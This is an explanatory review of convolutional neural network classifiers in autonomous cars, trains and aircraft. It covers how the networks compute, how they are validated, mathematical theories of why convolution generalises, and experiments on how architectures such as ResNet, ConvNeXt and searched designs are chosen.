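# Convolutional classifiers in autonomous systems: heuristic design, understanding and validation

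## Convolutional classifiers and their role in perception

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image. A CNN classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "background". *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) traces the design to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, a model loosely based on the visual cortex, and to LeNet, a 1998 network for recognising handwriting. It dates the wide use of CNNs from 2012, when researchers had both ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the computing power to train on it.

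Before training, engineers fix the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number and size of the filters, and how the layers connect. They mostly do this heuristically, by reusing a design that worked before or scored well in trials rather than deriving one from the task. This is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but when a car brakes based on the network's label, it matters whether anyone understands the network and whether anyone can validate it.

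### What a filter computes

Take a grey image x, where x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and a filter w, which is a small grid of numbers called weights. The filter's output at position (i, j) is

(x*w)(i, j) = Σ x(i+m, j+n) w(m, n)

with the sum running over the filter's rows m and columns n. In words: lay the filter on the image, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, add up the products, move along by one pixel and repeat. (Signal-processing textbooks flip the filter first and call this unflipped version cross-correlation. Since training sets the weights anyway, the difference has no consequence here.)

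Suppose a car's camera points at a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a pale wall. Three rows of pixels across the edge of the coat, and a filter of three rows and three columns, might look like this:

```
image                     filter
10  10  10  80  80  80    -1  0  1
10  10  10  80  80  80    -1  0  1
10  10  10  80  80  80    -1  0  1
```

At the leftmost position the filter covers only coat, and the products cancel to 0. One pixel to the right, it covers two columns of coat and one of wall. Each row then gives −10 + 0 + 80 = 70, and the three rows sum to 210. The next position also gives 210, and the last, which covers only wall, gives 0. The two outputs of 210 mark the vertical edge between coat and wall.

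The filter's outputs over the whole image form a grid called a feature map. A layer usually adds a constant, the bias, to each output and then applies a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0. For a pale coat against a dark wall, the same filter would give −210, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the layer needs another filter to detect such edges. Layers typically have many filters, each with its own feature map. For a colour image, the sum also runs over the red, green and blue channels, so a three-by-three filter has 27 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528.

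That saving comes from locality (each unit takes its input from a small patch) and weight sharing (all positions use the same weights). *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), explains that weight sharing also makes convolution equivariant to translation, meaning that when the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it. Convolution is not equivariant to changes of scale or rotation, the textbook adds. A pedestrian at half the distance appears about twice as tall in the image, and the network has to learn the connection between the two views from its training images because the convolution formula does not provide it.

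Pooling layers then shrink the feature maps by replacing each small block of values with its maximum or average. Taking the maximum of each pair turns the outputs 0, 210, 210, 0 into 210, 210. If the coat's edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 210, 210, 0, 0, which pool to 210, 0. Only one of the two pooled values changes, so pooling gives some tolerance to small movements but does not guarantee the same result. Further layers filter the pooled maps, and each unit's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it, grows with depth from a few pixels towards a whole figure.

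### From class scores to training

The last layers, often fully connected ones, combine the final feature maps into one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2.0 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "background" become about 0.82 and 0.18. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at the car supplier Bosch, warn against reading such a number as the probability that the label is right, because softmax divides the whole of 1 among the listed classes regardless of what is in front of the camera.

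Training sets the weights. It begins with random ones and a large set of images that people have labelled. For each image a loss function measures the error; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. In the example the loss is 0.20 if the picture does show a pedestrian and 1.70 if it does not. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss L would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

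w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. After very many such steps the loss on the training images is low. At no point does anybody tell the program what a pedestrian is. Nor does standard cross-entropy distinguish grave mistakes from harmless ones, and Abrecht and colleagues note that labelling a person as road is far more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck. Engineers can weight the loss to reflect this, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

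Classifiers are usually judged by held-out accuracy, the share of correct labels on test images that come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. It estimates performance in use only if the test images are independent of the training images and resemble the images the camera will capture in use. Splitting video frames at random can break that independence, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memorisation. Abrecht and colleagues mention Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that keeps each city's images within a single set. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), whose case study is the detection of runways from an approaching aircraft, likewise splits its images by runway.

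Ensuring that test images resemble those a network will process in use is harder, because conditions can change after testing. When the images in use differ from those the network was trained and tested on, the difference is called a distribution shift. Snow, an ageing lens or a camera from another manufacturer can cause one. Adversarial examples are a separate problem, in which someone deliberately makes a slight change to an input so that the network mislabels it. In the Bosch paper's illustration, a patch placed in the scene makes a network miss a stop sign, and the car drives on. A network with high held-out accuracy can still fail in either situation, because the test set contained neither shifted images nor adversarial examples.

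### The classifier in the perception chain

Gammelli and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. In the running example, the car's camera captures a frame and the perception software detects a pedestrian at the kerb. A tracker links this detection to those from earlier frames, a planner decides to slow down, and a controller applies the brakes, which changes what the camera records next.

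Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, put the loop into one equation. Writing q for the state of the vehicle (its position, heading and speed), it reads

q(t+1) = f(q(t), g(h(s(q(t), e))))

Here s is the sensor, which produces an image from the state and the surroundings e, such as light and road surface. The network h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a steering or braking command, and f is the physics of the vehicle. Engineers can write down f and g, but s and h are harder to describe because nobody knows exactly how light and wet asphalt affect the image, or how the image affects the network's output.

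The equation also shows why a wrong label need not cause an accident. A car at 50 km/h with a camera taking 30 frames a second covers less than half a metre per frame, so a tracker can bridge one missed frame with little harm. If the misses last two seconds, the car travels 28 metres. Consecutive misses may well occur, since successive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same light. Accuracy on single images doesn't measure how often this happens. Other machines also depend on detection in this way. In aircraft landing, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), software estimates the aircraft's position from the detected runway, and a detection error propagates into the guidance.

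Strictly speaking, a classifier gives each image one label, which is not enough for driving. Detectors also locate objects, by outputting a set of boxes, each with a class. Some first propose regions and then classify each of them, while the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Segmentation labels every pixel. Abrecht and colleagues exclude single-label classification from their analysis because driving requires these denser outputs. Much of the research on how CNNs work nevertheless studies single-label classifiers, which are simpler, and applying its findings to detectors has to be justified separately. Detectors still classify, but they can also fail by placing no box around an object.

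In direct steering, or end-to-end control, one network maps camera images to steering commands or other actions without having to produce intermediate labels such as "pedestrian". Testers can then judge only the driving. If the system has a separate perception stage, they can also compare the network's labels with what was really on the road, which makes it much easier to find out why a car failed to stop.

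### What "understood" and "validated" mean

People who ask whether a CNN is understood may be asking different questions. A theorist wants to know why such networks generalise, meaning why weights fitted to a finite set of images also give correct labels on new ones. An engineer with a trained network wants to know what it has learned, such as whether its pedestrian score depends on legs or on the pavement beneath them. An accident investigator wants to know why the network gave a particular answer to a single frame. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, a complete theory of generalisation would do little to explain the answer the investigator is studying.

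In 2018, Hadji and Wildes wrote that CNNs had set records across computer vision, while many researchers used them as black boxes with only a vague idea of why they worked. They found little understanding of how the networks fail, and asked what the learned filters had captured and why some design choices were better than others. For example, early networks used average pooling and later ones mostly used max pooling, but the field switched mainly because of small differences in performance.

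Researchers have worked on all of these questions in the eight years since, but the complaint remains. Abrecht and colleagues still list incomprehensibility among their safety concerns, because it leaves engineers with little beyond statistical tests of a black box. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks in its guidance for evidence about a network's internal representation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) describe producing that evidence as an open problem.

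A network is validated if there is good evidence that it meets its requirements in its operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speed, time of day) under which the system is meant to work. In principle, validation does not depend on understanding the network's weights. It does depend on having a requirement that includes a tolerable failure rate, and "recognise pedestrians" is a poor requirement.

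A definition of "pedestrian" would have to settle whether to include a person on an electric scooter, a mannequin in a shop window, or a child whose head alone shows above a parked car. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many detection datasets contain no scooters, so detectors would generally label the rider a pedestrian, though a scooter moves quite differently from someone on foot. A committee could rule on each case, but it could not write its rulings in terms of the grid of brightness values that the network receives. The number of possible colour images 224 pixels square, at 256 levels per channel, has more than 360,000 digits. No one knows a formula that picks out the images with a pedestrian in them, and if someone did, there would be no need for a CNN. In practice the labelled images serve as the specification, with all their gaps and labelling errors.

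One way around the difficulty is to state the requirement for the whole vehicle. Hsieh and colleagues observe that a "lane" is hard to define in pixel intensities, but the rule that the car must stay in its lane is clear. The rule that it must not hit people is also clear. Such rules provide a clear test of success, but they don't specify how well the network must perform, because that depends on the tracker, the brakes and the traffic.

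Narrower tasks can be specified more completely. In the runway case study, the conditions fit in a short list: the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of that runway only, and the approach takes place in clear daylight. The list doesn't define what a runway looks like in pixels, but the scenes vary far less than those on a city street. On railways, a vision system can instead be compared with a human driver. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) explains that European rules allow a simplified safety approval if the system's functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Hardly any data had been published on how well drivers spot obstacles, so the paper provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle from controlled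 experiments.

### Where convolutional networks run today

The vision transformer is now a serious alternative to the CNN. It cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to compute how strongly each patch should influence every other. Its design does not favour neighbouring pixels, so it must learn spatial relations from data. Gammelli and colleagues report that transformers typically do worse than CNNs of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, and match or exceed them after pre-training on 14 million or more. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so halving the side of each patch gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs to compute.

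The textbook calls vision transformers ubiquitous in robotics, but considers CNNs competitive or better where data are scarce or where small onboard computers must keep up in real time. For cars, *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concludes that CNNs "remain the most widely adopted for onboard deployment", citing their balance of speed and accuracy and the mature tools for accelerating them. But performance was close in its comparison of published models on BDD100K, a driving dataset. On a standard detection score out of 100, a CNN of the YOLO family reached 83.3 and a hybrid of CNN and transformer reached 84.6. Both ran at more than 30 frames a second, though on hardware that differed from study to study. Because these are research models, the comparison is weak evidence about what any given production car contains. Hybrids, in which convolutional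 layers extract features for a transformer to combine, also make it harder to say how widely each architecture is used.

Driverless trains date to the 1970s, according to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), and run mainly on metros and similar lines where restricted access and platform doors let the system assume a clear track. Systems on open lines cannot assume this, and the leading perception systems there rely primarily on cameras with machine learning. Earlier obstacle detectors compared successive images and often raised false alarms, according to *RailVQA* (2026), which lists CNNs and YOLO-based detectors among the newer approaches. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes one method that uses a CNN only to find the rails, after which other software searches that part of the image for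 obstacles.

For aircraft, published work focuses mainly on landing. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for autonomous landing, cites several runway detectors from the YOLO family. Valentin and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer on the second version of the LARD dataset to locate key points of the runway. Both kinds of network are still research models, and a developer who wanted to put either into an airliner would face the same demand for evidence.

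## Mathematical theories of why convolution helps

Theorists want to know why CNNs generalise to new images. An experiment ten years ago showed that a CNN can have enough weights to memorise its training images, so training can succeed without finding anything general about the classes.

### Networks that can memorise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training image's label with one drawn at random, so one cat might be labelled "truck" and the next "frog", and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A small version of a CNN called Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, learned all the random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.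 When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but scored 85.75% on the test images. A larger Inception network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels on ImageNet.

This is a problem for classical statistical learning theory, which tries to bound the generalisation gap for all networks of a given architecture at once. The gap is the difference between a network's error on its training images and its expected error on new ones. The bound is tighter when the architecture has less capacity (ability to fit arbitrary labels). In the experiment, the same architecture had a gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends only on the architecture must hold in both cases, so it cannot be much lower than 90 points, which is too high to show whether the network works on real images.

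The methods engineers use to discourage memorising, such as penalising large weights or cropping the training images at random, don't solve the puzzle either. Together they raised the network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them.

The puzzle is still open. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a popular answer, that training is biased towards simple functions among the many that fit the training data perfectly. They object that "simple" here describes a single trained network, for example one with small weights, and that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good performance on new data. The classical theory has such a theorem only for the simplicity of a whole class of functions.

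Theorists have partial results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far training moves the weights from a distribution chosen in advance. These bounds have given informative guarantees for networks on the scale of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, Ariosto (2024) derives a bound that depends on the size of the last layer rather than the total number of weights. It improves on a classical bound by several orders of magnitude when the training set is very large, but Ariosto still writes that the field lacks a suitable theoretical framework for how networks learn and generalise.

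Zhang and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with about 1.74 million weights, slightly more than the CNN had. Like the CNN, it learned both the true and the random labels perfectly, but with true labels its test accuracy was 52.39%, 33 points below the CNN's. Since both networks could memorise the training set and had nearly the same number of weights, the difference must come from how the weights are arranged and trained. Theorists have made more progress on explaining this difference than on explaining generalisation as a whole.

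### Why fully connected networks need more images

A sufficiently wide fully connected network can compute anything that a CNN can if its surplus weights are zero and the right groups of the remaining weights are equal. If it does worse, it is because training does not find those weights. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) turned this observation into a proof about sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error.

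The argument relies on rotational symmetry. An image can be treated as a list of d numbers, and the same rotation in d-dimensional space can be applied to every training and test image. Each new "pixel" is then a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and a person would see only noise. A fully connected network still makes each prediction with the same probability as before, provided that its initial weights are Gaussian random numbers and it is trained by ordinary gradient descent. This is because its first layer takes weighted sums of all the inputs, and neither the initial weights nor the training steps favour any direction. The network can therefore benefit from the relationship between neighbouring pixels only by learning it from the examples.

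A toy task shows how the symmetry increases the number of training examples needed. Each input has a single non-zero entry, either +1 or −1, at one of d places, and the label is the sign of that entry. Because of the symmetry, the fully connected network's prediction can depend only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. If no training example has its non-zero entry in the same place as the new input, these products are all zero whether the new entry is +1 or −1, so the network does no better than chance. After d/2 examples, at least half the places are still unseen, so the network gets at least a quarter of new inputs wrong on average. A filter one entry wide, applied at every place, could learn the rule from one example.

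The main result uses inputs of d independent Gaussian numbers, labeled by whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. Fully connected networks need on the order of d² examples to learn this task, while a suitable CNN needs only a constant number, regardless of d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and d² is about 9.4 million, but this figure does not predict how many examples a network would need, because the bound omits an unknown constant factor. For Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the symmetry is weaker and the proven gap shrinks to order d versus a constant.

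Li and colleagues also tested networks on real CIFAR-10 images, where the task was to decide whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. The CNNs consistently did better. The task is artificial, but the result shows that the gap is not limited to Gaussian noise.

### Locality and weight sharing

A CNN differs from a fully connected network in its locality and weight sharing. To separate the effects of the two, theorists also study locally connected networks, in which each unit reads a small patch but every position has its own weights.

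Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, compared the three on an artificial task in which the input consists of k patches of d numbers each and one of the patches contains the signal. Suppose a colour image 40 pixels square is cut into 16 patches of 10 by 10 pixels, so that k = 16 and d = 300. Leaving out the unknown constants, their bounds come to:

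| Architecture | Bound on examples needed | With k = 16, d = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most k + d | 316 |
| Locally connected | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 4,800 to 5,056 |
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 76,800 |

In this example, weight sharing and locality each save a factor of about 15. Sharing helps because a locally connected network that has learned to recognise the signal in the top left patch has to learn it again for the bottom right.

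On another measure the two properties are far from equal. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied the learning curve, which describes how the test error ε falls as the number n of training examples grows:

ε ~ n^(−β)

Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as many examples, where β is the exponent. For a general function of d inputs, β is about 1/d, so with only ten inputs, halving the error takes 1,024 times the data. Theorists call this the curse of dimensionality. Favero and colleagues cite exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for good CNNs on ImageNet, which means that halving the error takes between four and ten times the data. Images must therefore have some structure that the networks exploit.

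The structure they tested is a target function that adds up contributions from small patches. They found

β = α/s

where s is the number of input values that the filter covers and α measures how smooth the target is. The formula holds if the patches that matter fit inside the filter and the target is not too smooth. The total number of inputs does not appear in it. For targets generated by random networks with ReLUs, α is 3. A three-by-three filter on a grey image has s = 9, so β is 1/3 and halving the error takes 8 times the data. With a five-by-five filter it takes about 320 times. Networks with and without weight sharing have the same exponent, so in this setting sharing can save at most a constant factor, while locality decides whether learning is feasible at all.

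The calculation is less secure than the other proofs in this area because it uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though Favero and colleagues confirmed the exponents numerically and proved a similar result under further assumptions. It also replaces the network with a kernel method, which corresponds to an extremely wide network with one hidden layer whose weights barely change during training. Unlike real CNNs, such a network never learns new filters.

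### A teacher and two students

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analyse networks whose filters do change. They use a teacher-student model, in which a fixed teacher network produces the correct answers and a student network learns to reproduce them. Because the theorist knows the teacher's weights, they can measure exactly how much the student has learned.

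An input has P positions with D features at each. Take P = 4 and arrange the positions in a ring, numbered 0 to 3. If the teacher's filter, or kernel, covers two positions, it consists of two lists of D weights, w₀ and w₁, and the teacher's output is

f(x) = Σ g( (w₀·x_p + w₁·x_(p+1)) / √(2D) )

with the sum running over the four positions and position 4 meaning position 0 again. The function g is a smooth S-shaped curve. The kernel reads positions 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 0. A convolutional student with a kernel of the same size has 2D weights to learn. A locally connected student has four separate kernels and 8D weights. Both train by gradient descent on a fresh random example at every step, so they never see the same example twice, and Mori and Weber derive equations that describe their progress exactly in the limit of large D.

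When the four positions are statistically independent, the convolutional student goes through exactly the same sequence of errors as the locally connected student, but four times as fast. If it reaches some error after 10,000 examples, the locally connected student reaches it after 40,000. In general the factor is P, because each example provides the shared kernel with a correction from all P positions, whereas each separate kernel gets a correction only from its own position. Simulations with D = 1,000 already match the equations. Neighbouring positions in a photograph are far from independent, so a filter that visits some 50,000 of them may not learn 50,000 times as fast.

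Locality has a smaller effect in this model. The number of examples the student needs to learn the teacher is on the order of D if their kernels are the same size, and D log D if the student's is larger. Suppose the teacher's kernel covers one position and the student's covers two. The student can then reproduce the teacher by putting the right weights in either slot and zeros in the other. It starts out almost equally close to both solutions and gets stuck halfway between them, at an error well above zero. A random imbalance of about 1/√D in the initial weights eventually moves it towards one solution. The imbalance grows exponentially, but it starts so small that it takes a time proportional to log D to become noticeable. Mori and Weber found this by solving their equations numerically and did not prove it.

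This does not necessarily contradict Favero and colleagues, who found locality decisive, because the two models are analysed in different limits. Mori and Weber keep the number of positions fixed and let the number of features at each position grow, which they consider natural for the deeper layers of a CNN. Their student also has to find only one kernel, while the kernel method has to approximate an arbitrary function of each patch. It seems that both properties help and that their relative importance depends on the task.

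Correlation between positions complicates the picture further. Let every pair of positions have correlation c, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to the teacher's answers. After long training at a small step size η, some error remains:

```
convolutional:      (ησ²/π) [ P/√(1+2T) + P(P−1)c/√((1+T)² − T²c²) ]
locally connected:  (ησ²/π)   P/√(1+2T)
```

where T is the mean square of the teacher's weights. With P = 4, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the convolutional student's error is about 2.3 times the other's. An error in the shared kernel affects all four positions, and when the inputs at those positions resemble each other, the resulting errors add up. The errors of four separate kernels are independent and partly cancel.

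That comparison uses the same step size for both students, which slightly disadvantages the convolutional one because it learns faster and can use smaller steps. When Mori and Weber chose the best step size for each student and each training length, the locally connected student did better in short training runs and the convolutional one in long runs. For four positions, one-position kernels, c = 0.5 and σ = T = 1, their approximate formula gives a changeover at about 2D examples. In this model, weight sharing therefore helps under correlation if training is long enough.

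### Depth and hierarchical data

None of these results explains why CNNs have many layers. The usual explanation is that objects are hierarchical. For example, a pedestrian has legs, a leg has a shoe, and the shoe has edges. Favero and colleagues note that earlier work showed that deep convolutional networks can express hierarchical functions much more efficiently than shallow ones. That alone doesn't show that training will find these functions.

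*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) studies the learning problem with the Random Hierarchy Model, a recipe for artificial data. A class label generates a short group of high-level features, each of these generates a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Every feature can be represented by several alternative groups, just as a leg may appear in jeans or in a stocking. With three levels, two features per group and three alternative groups per feature, it takes seven choices to generate an input of eight symbols from the label, so each class has 3⁷ = 2,187 different inputs. With six levels, an input has 64 symbols and each class has about 10³⁰ inputs. No training set could cover them, so a network has to learn which groups are interchangeable.

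Whether it can succeed depends on the rules. Suppose all features are 0 or 1 and come in pairs. One possible rule represents a high-level 1 by the pairs 10 and 11, and a high-level 0 by 00 and 01. The first symbol of the pair then determines the high-level feature. In general, random rules produce some correlation between single low-level features and the features above them. But if the rule represents 1 by 01 and 10, and 0 by 00 and 11, neither symbol is informative without the other. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that, with this variant, the task becomes learning a parity function, that is, whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Knowing seven of eight symbols then gives no information about the label. Both kinds of data are equally hierarchical, so hierarchy alone cannot explain why images are learnable. Small parts also have to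 carry some information about the class, as a patch of tyre does about cars.

Favero's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, addresses both locality and hierarchy. It shows that infinitely wide CNNs can escape the curse of dimensionality by adapting to the spatial scale of a local target. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, it proves that the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Such a result would be desirable for a pedestrian classifier, but this one does not automatically apply to classifiers.

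### From the theorems to a network in a car

All these theorists assume a task with structure that suits convolution. Mori and Weber's teacher is itself a convolutional network, Favero and colleagues' target is a sum over patches, and in the Random Hierarchy Model every input symbol is generated from the label. The theorems therefore show that convolution helps if the task meets conditions such as being local and looking the same at every position. Road images probably meet these conditions only in part, though this has to be tested empirically. The sky is usually at the top, distant pedestrians are smaller and nearer the horizon, and most pixels in a street scene have nothing to do with the pedestrian.

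The results also concern average error, which can hide rare failures. If one image in 10,000 shows someone in a wheelchair and the network misses every one of them, its average error rises by only 0.01 percentage points, and no learning curve would reveal the problem. The results assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover distribution shift. An engineer also can't use an order of magnitude such as D log D to calculate how many images to collect, because the constants are unknown and the equations don't describe a deep network trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset.

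The theory is more useful for choosing an architecture. It gives good reasons to use small filters, to share them across positions and, more tentatively, to stack them in many layers. These reasons mostly concern the amount of training data, which fits Gammelli and colleagues' report that vision transformers, which lack built-in locality, catch up with CNNs once the pre-training set is large enough.

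The theory does not determine what filter size, depth or number of filters per layer a network should have. The ideal filter is just large enough to cover the patches that matter, but nobody knows how large those are for a pedestrian. The right depth would depend on how many levels the hierarchy of real objects has, which is also unknown. Favero and colleagues' kernels correspond to infinitely many filters per layer and Mori and Weber's convolutional student has one, so neither model can help an engineer choose between 64 and 128.

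These models also omit block types, the small standard arrangements of layers that designers repeat throughout a network. Such details affect accuracy: when Zhang and colleagues removed batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the outputs of each layer during training, from their small Inception network, its test accuracy fell from 85.75% to 82.00%. None of the theorems predicts this drop, and engineers find it by training both versions.

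## Experiments on how architectures are chosen

Since theory does not determine a CNN's depth, width (the number of filters per layer) or block type, designers choose them by experiment. They change part of a network that already works, train the new version, and keep the change if the new version scores better on a benchmark, usually ImageNet.

### From AlexNet to ConvNeXt

AlexNet, whose success on ImageNet in 2012 made CNNs popular, had eight layers and filters of three different sizes. VGG (2014) used three-by-three filters throughout and stacked up to 19 layers. ResNet (2015) used skip connections to go much deeper. These add a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction.

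*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2016) describes the main experiment behind ResNet. Without skip connections, a 34-layer network had an error of 28.5% on ImageNet, slightly worse than an 18-layer network's 27.9%, although the deeper network could in principle compute everything the shallower one could. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. This is an ablation, a test that compares a network with and without one component.

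EfficientNet (2019) used an automated search to find a small network, then enlarged it by fixed factors. Each time the computation roughly doubles, the depth grows by a factor of 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the side of the input image by 1.15. These factors came from trying out combinations on the small network.

ConvNeXt was a response to vision transformers, which had begun to outscore CNNs. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modified a 50-layer ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer while keeping it convolutional. Each row of the table adds one change to the network in the row above.

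| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Longer training with more varied images | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4% |
| First layer reads separate 4-by-4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolution (each filter reads one channel) | 78.3% |
| More filters per layer | 80.5% |
| Inverted bottleneck (blocks wider in the middle than at the ends) | 80.6% |
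| Depthwise layer moved to the start of the block | 79.9% |
| 7-by-7 filters instead of 3-by-3 | 80.6% |
| A smooth nonlinearity (GELU) instead of the ReLU | 80.6% |
| Fewer nonlinearities | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the feature maps | 82.0% |

The largest gain in accuracy, 2.7 points, came from better training, before any changes to the architecture. Two of those changes lowered accuracy, but Liu and colleagues kept them because they reduced the computation needed to run the network. They then used the freed computation for more and larger filters.

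Each change was tried on top of the earlier ones, so the table does not show what a change would do alone or in a different order. It also does not show why a change had the effect it did. Filters larger than seven by seven brought no further gain, but this result is for one network on ImageNet.

### Why batch normalisation works

Designers sometimes give a reason for a component that turns out to be doubtful. When Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015, they argued that it speeds up training by solving a problem they called internal covariate shift. As training changes the early layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, and the later layers have to keep adapting. Batch normalisation holds the mean and variance of these inputs steady.

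In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the original explanation, that batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. They added random noise after each batch normalisation layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. This made the later layers' inputs shift even more than in a network without batch normalisation, which should have removed most of the benefit if the explanation were right. The noisy network still trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and faster than one with none. The researchers proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which lets gradient descent take larger steps.

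In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, removing batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 3.75 points, a result compatible with both explanations. An ablation shows that a component helps in a given network, but finding out why takes a separate experiment, like the noise experiment.

### Automated search

In neural architecture search, a program tries out architectures. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) divide this process into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program may consider, the search method picks candidates from it, and the evaluation method estimates how good each candidate is.

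A popular search space comes from the DARTS method, which builds a network by repeating a small module called a cell. In each cell, several links connect a few nodes, and the program chooses one of eight operations for each link, such as a convolution or a pooling step. People choose the cell's general form and how many times it repeats.

The most reliable way to evaluate candidate architectures is to train each one fully, but the first search programs needed thousands of days of graphics processor time to do this. Later programs stop training early, or have all candidates share one set of weights so that none has to start from scratch. Both shortcuts estimate a candidate's quality less accurately.

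The simplest search method is to pick candidate architectures at random. Li and Talwalkar combined it with early stopping, which abandons the weaker candidates after a little training and spends the time on the others. On CIFAR-10, the architecture they found had a test error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading and far more complicated method. DARTS still did better, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Some of those comparisons had allowed random search only a few tries. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced search methods at major conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

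Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used an even simpler baseline, with no search at all. For each of eight search methods, they drew eight architectures at random from the method's own search space and trained them in the way the method prescribes. They then ran the search eight times, trained the architectures it found in the same way, and computed the relative improvement

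RI = 100 × (accuracy with search − accuracy of random architectures) / accuracy of random architectures

If the random architectures average 80% and the searched ones 82%, RI is 2.5. The comparison covered five datasets of objects, sports, scenes and flowers, which gives 40 combinations of method and dataset. The searched architectures did worse than the random ones in 13 of them, and RI was above 1 in only seven. RI ranged from −3.44 to +2.87, and only PDARTS beat the random architectures on all five datasets.

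Searching the DARTS space achieves little because nearly all its architectures perform about equally well. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random ones on CIFAR-10, the worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%. Retraining with a different random seed substantially changed their ranking. Even a deliberately poor set of operations, with filters as large as 11 by 11, lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. The training procedure mattered far more, since adding the known tricks to a basic procedure raised accuracy by over 3 points. With all of them, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

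So most of the performance came from the search space and the training procedure, which people had designed. The study doesn't show whether searches that use more computation do better, since it included only programs that need less than four days on one graphics processor, and six of the eight were DARTS or variants of it.

More recently, researchers have used language models to propose architectures. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments, and reports 106 successful designs, all for language models, not image classifiers. One language model writes each proposal and a motivation for it. After training, another interprets the score by comparing the design with the most closely related ones. This is weaker than a controlled test of the motivation, because related designs can differ in several ways at once. A better score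 is evidence for the design, but the stated reason may still be wrong, as with batch normalisation.

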